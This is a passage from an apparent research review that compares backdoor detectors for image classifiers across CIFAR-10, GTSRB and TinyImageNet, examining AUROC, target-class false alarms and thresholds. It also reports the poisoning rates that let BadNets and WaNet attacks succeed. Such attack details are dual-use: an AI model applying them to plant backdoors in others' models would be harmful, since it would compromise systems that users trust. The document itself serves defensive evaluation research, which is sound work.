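On average, the detectors score almost as well on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, with mean AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.829. Of the 45 AUROCs, 22 are higher on GTSRB and 23 are lower. About half of the changes are 0.06 or smaller, and many of those could be chance, but 12 are larger than 0.1. TED++ is the only detector with no change larger than 0.1.

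Hou and colleagues found similar differences between CIFAR-10 and SubImageNet-200. Against IAD, SCALE-UP fell from 0.967 to 0.322 and STRIP from 0.962 to 0.528, while IBD-PSC stayed above 0.98 on both datasets.

Failed triggers can't explain the drops for Trojan and TaCT, because both attacks had an ASR above 99% on both datasets. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the drop for TaCT would be almost five standard errors even if each AUROC came from only 50 poisoned and 50 clean images.

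### What could explain them?

Le and colleagues don't explain either drop. Hou and colleagues offer a partial explanation for GTSRB in general. They suggest that the network overfits its clean images, and some of them then withstand the detector's changes as well as poisoned images do. Guo and colleagues suggested the same explanation for simple datasets.

Overfitting can't fully explain SCALE-UP's result, though. In the basic version of SCALE-UP, a poisoned image that keeps its label in every brightened copy gets the maximum score of 1.0. If every poisoned image did this, no clean image could score higher, and the AUROC would be at least 0.5, the value when every pair is tied. An AUROC of 0.215 therefore means many Trojan images lost their label when SCALE-UP brightened them. This argument is less strict for the version with reference images, which adjusts the scores by class. Capping bright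 pixels could have erased the trigger, but then it's unclear why this didn't happen on CIFAR-10.

Overfitting doesn't explain IBD-PSC's result against TaCT either. Overfitting would make clean images look suspicious whatever the attack, yet IBD-PSC has an AUROC of 0.964 against BadNets on GTSRB. Its F1 against TaCT is zero, so it flagged none of the poisoned images. The cause could be the source class Le and colleagues chose, the number of layers IBD-PSC amplified, or something particular to that one network. Training several GTSRB networks with different source classes would help separate these possible causes.

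The contrast is even larger for activation clustering, an older method that splits the images assigned to a class into two groups by their internal features and treats the smaller group as poisoned. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) reports that it caught 99.5% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10 but 0.3% on GTSRB. The paper's plots of the features just before the final classification layers show poisoned and clean GTSRB images mixed together.

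The two groups still differed, but in other layers. Jebreel and colleagues built a detector that selects three of the later layers for each class. In those layers, it measures how closely an image's features match those of trusted images from the predicted class. It caught nearly every poisoned image on GTSRB and 98% on CIFAR-10.

However, they used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 for GTSRB, so the network changed along with the dataset. Activation clustering also caught none of their Blend images on GTSRB, but it removed 95.6% of the Blend images from a GTSRB training set in Qi and colleagues' tests, so the dataset alone can't explain the failure.

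Which dataset is easier for a detector can even differ between papers. In the TED++ paper, STRIP's AUROC against BadNets was much higher on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. In tests by Jebreel and colleagues, STRIP caught 68.7% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10 but only 32.0% on GTSRB, with similar false positive rates.

### How the number of classes affects AUROC

One difference between the datasets follows directly from the definition of AUROC. Take a fixed set of poisoned images and sort the pairs by the class of the clean image. If *w*ᵢ is the share of clean images that belong to class *i*, and *A*ᵢ is the AUROC of the poisoned images against the clean images of that class alone, then

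AUROC = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*A*ₖ,

where *k* is the number of classes. Every clean image takes part in the same number of pairs, so each class counts in proportion to its number of clean images.

This matters most for the target class, because a detector is most likely to confuse its clean images with poisoned ones, which the network gives the same label. If all the clean images in that class outscored every poisoned image, *A*ᵢ for the class would be 0 instead of 1, and the overall AUROC would fall by the class's share of the clean images.

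| Test set | Share of clean images in the target class | Largest possible loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.10 |
| GTSRB | 0.5% to 5.9% | 0.005 to 0.059 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| TinyImageNet, all 200 classes | 0.5% | 0.005 |

GTSRB has a range because its classes have between 60 and 750 test images each. Hou and colleagues used class 0 as the target in their main tests. In GTSRB's standard numbering, class 0 is the 20 km/h speed limit, which has only 60 test images. A total failure on the target class could therefore be almost as hard to see in their GTSRB results as in TinyImageNet results.

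Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0 against clean images of the target class and 0.99 against clean images of every other class. Its overall AUROC would be 0.891 on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on TinyImageNet, so it would look excellent on TinyImageNet despite having the same flaw on both datasets.

Small test sets make this worse. If Le and colleagues drew 50 clean images at random from TinyImageNet, as seems likely, there is a 78% chance that none came from the target class. On CIFAR-10, that chance is about 0.5%.

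A user's images may also have a very different mix of classes. If the target class is a common road sign, a detector that rejects clean images of that sign would cause far more false alarms than users would expect from its AUROC. With a separate AUROC for each class, users could put their own class shares into the formula.

### False alarms in the target class

Hou and colleagues reported false alarm rates on CIFAR-10 separately for the target class and the other classes. The table shows IBD-PSC's results for five of the eight attacks they tested. The last column is calculated from the two before it, with a weight of 10% for the target class.

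| Attack | AUROC | Target class flagged | Other classes flagged | All clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Blend | 0.998 | 18.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| ISSBA | 1.000 | 17.2% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| BATT | 0.999 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| WaNet | 0.984 | 69.2% | 8.2% | 14.3% |

A high false alarm rate in the target class has two possible causes. The clean images may score as high as the poisoned ones, in which case no threshold can separate them. Or they may score above the threshold but below the poisoned images, in which case raising the threshold would help.

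For ISSBA, the AUROC suggests that IBD-PSC's default threshold of 0.9 is too low. An AUROC that rounds to 1.000 is at least 0.9995, so at most 0.05% of all pairs are in the wrong order. The target class supplies a tenth of the pairs, so at most 0.5% of its pairs can be wrong. If the 17.2% of target-class images that IBD-PSC flagged were indistinguishable from poisoned images, the AUROC could be at most 0.991. A higher threshold should therefore remove most of these false alarms and miss few attacks.

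This reasoning holds only if the AUROC and the false alarm rates come from the same run. We can partly check this using the F1. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, a detector that flags 2.3% of clean images can have an F1 of at most 0.989. Hou and colleagues report 0.986 for ISSBA, which is consistent with a single run but doesn't prove it.

WaNet is the only one of the eight attacks whose reported figures are inconsistent with each other. Flagging 14.3% of clean images limits the F1 to 0.933 even if the detector catches every attack, but the reported F1 is 0.956. The figures probably come from different runs, so we can't use them to tell how much of the 69.2% is due to overlapping scores.

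IBD-PSC's trouble with the target class is unsurprising. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that strong enough amplification makes a backdoored network assign every image to the target class. Clean images from other classes would then lose their label, but clean target-class images would keep theirs, as poisoned images do. In practice, they found to their surprise that moderate amplification often pushed clean target-class images towards a hard-to-recognise class, such as cats. They leave the reason to future work, and don't explain why WaNet is so much worse than BadNets.

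SCALE-UP's problem is more general. It flagged between 54% and 94% of clean target-class images across the eight attacks. The two highest rates were 93.9% for ISSBA and 93.8% for Ada-Patch, yet its AUROC against ISSBA was still 0.942.

### One threshold for all datasets?

A threshold that works on one dataset can cause many false alarms on another. The table shows the share of clean images, or of tests on clean models, that each detector wrongly flagged with the same settings on every dataset.

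| Detector | What it judges | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | images | 2.1–3.0% | 6.1–7.0% | 0.3–0.4% (SubImageNet-200) |
| Jebreel and colleagues' detector | images | 1.3% | 5.9% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | models | 28% | 38% | 90% (TinyImageNet, 40 classes) |
| PT-RED | models | 38% | 58% | 0% (TinyImageNet, 40 classes) |

The IBD-PSC figures come from five backdoor-free networks per dataset. Jebreel and colleagues flag an image if its similarity to trusted images is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for its predicted class. If similarities were normally distributed, this would flag 0.6% of clean images. They used 10% of the test images for calibration, which leaves only about six for the smallest GTSRB classes, too few to estimate the average and standard deviation reliably. This may be one reason for the higher rate on GTSRB.

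The last two rows come from the class subspace orthogonalization paper by Yang and colleagues. Neural Cleanse and PT-RED both search for the smallest change that makes a model assign images to a given class, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged 90% of the clean models and PT-RED flagged none, so a stricter threshold there would reduce false alarms for Neural Cleanse but not for PT-RED. Each percentage is based on only ten models, and the type of network also differed between datasets.

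Some researchers choose a separate threshold for each dataset. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) alter clean images so that the model misclassifies them and check whether the wrong answers are concentrated in one class. They measure this with an anomaly index. They flag a model if its index is above 3.5 on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on GTSRB or 10.0 on TinyImageNet, but give no reason for these values.

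More classes call for a higher threshold, because each class is another chance for a clean model to produce an outlier, but the increase should be modest. If the scores of clean classes followed a normal distribution and the index counted standard deviations, a threshold of 3.5 for 10 classes would have to rise to about 3.9 for 43 classes and 4.2 for 200 to keep the same rate of false alarms. The rest of the increase to 10.0 must have another cause, such as differently shaped distributions or a choice to allow fewer false alarms.

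Even with a separate threshold for TinyImageNet, the method caught only 69% of backdoored models there, compared with 92% on GTSRB. The average AUROC also fell, from 0.991 to 0.868, so the threshold isn't the only problem. Anyone using a fourth dataset would have to guess the threshold.

### Why is there less evidence on TinyImageNet?

Le and colleagues tested only three detectors against four attacks on TinyImageNet, which gives 12 results, compared with 45 on each of the other datasets. They left out the detectors SCALE-UP and STRIP and the attacks WaNet and TaCT there, so four of the five largest changes between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB can't be checked on a third dataset.

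This table compares the mean AUROCs over the same four attacks (BadNets, Ada-Patch, Trojan and SSDT).

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | 0.833 | 0.856 | 0.821 |
| TED | 0.846 | 0.948 | 0.694 |
| TED++ | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.892 |

TED has by far the largest drop on TinyImageNet. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to the small reference set, though that set had five images per class on all three datasets.

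Another possible reason is that the networks classify TinyImageNet images poorly. The four backdoored networks classify only 56% to 59% of clean images correctly, and the clean network 61%, compared with more than 92% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on GTSRB. TED flags images that move from one class to another inside the network, and a clean image that the network misclassifies may well move between classes too. If the test included misclassified images, about two in five clean images on TinyImageNet could have looked suspicious for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Le and colleagues don't say whether they included them.

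Low accuracy may have the opposite effect on IBD-PSC, which flags images whose predictions stay confident. A network's confidence in clean images will fall quickly if it is low to begin with. This would fit IBD-PSC's very low false alarm rate on SubImageNet-200, where the backdoored networks had accuracies between 70% and 82%, and its AUROCs above 0.95 against three of the four attacks on TinyImageNet. With only three or four datasets, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

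Some papers also use only part of a dataset. Yang and colleagues used the first 40 classes of TinyImageNet. Their results aren't directly comparable to results on all 200 classes, because the task is easier for the network and the target class has five times the weight in the AUROC.

Computing time is one reason for these shortcuts. Yang and colleagues left the UNICORN detector out of their TinyImageNet tests because it took too long to run. They also left out the Label-Consistent attack, which failed on TinyImageNet even with a high share of poisoned training images.

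### Larger images and larger models

An attack may need to be stronger to work on a harder dataset. Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR of about 90%. For BadNets, 0.1% was enough on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but the 40-class version of TinyImageNet needed 1%, even with a larger patch (5 × 5 pixels instead of 3 × 3). That is 200 poisoned images, compared with 50 on CIFAR-10, even though the training set is much smaller.

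Hou and colleagues found a sharper difference for WaNet. When they poisoned 2% of the training images, the ASR was 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on SubImageNet-200. At 10%, the attack worked on both. A table that uses 10% everywhere therefore gives WaNet far more poisoned images than it needs on CIFAR-10, but an amount closer to the minimum on larger images.

The type of network also matters. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) examined the last layer of several backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor, the target class had the largest bias, a constant that the network adds to a class's score. In a GoogLeNet with the same kind of backdoor, the clearest sign was in the weights. One attack can leave different traces in two networks trained on the same small images, so results from ResNet-18 may not hold for much larger models.

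Some detectors would have to change before anyone could test them on such models. IBD-PSC amplifies batch-normalisation layers, but standard vision transformers use a different kind of normalisation. It also runs five altered copies of the model, which takes few resources for ResNet-18 but many for a model that barely fits in memory. Le and colleagues acknowledge that TED++ could become slow on very deep networks, because it compares each image with the reference images at every layer.

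Model-level detectors that search for a trigger class by class have a worse problem with large datasets. Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days to check a model with 250 classes, according to *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. If the time grows in proportion to the number of classes, checking a model trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K would take about a month.

Recent papers have tested larger networks more often than larger images. Yang and colleagues included a vision transformer in December 2025, but trained it on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues included ImageNet-1K in their 2025 review, but mainly measured ASR and clean accuracy, not AUROC.
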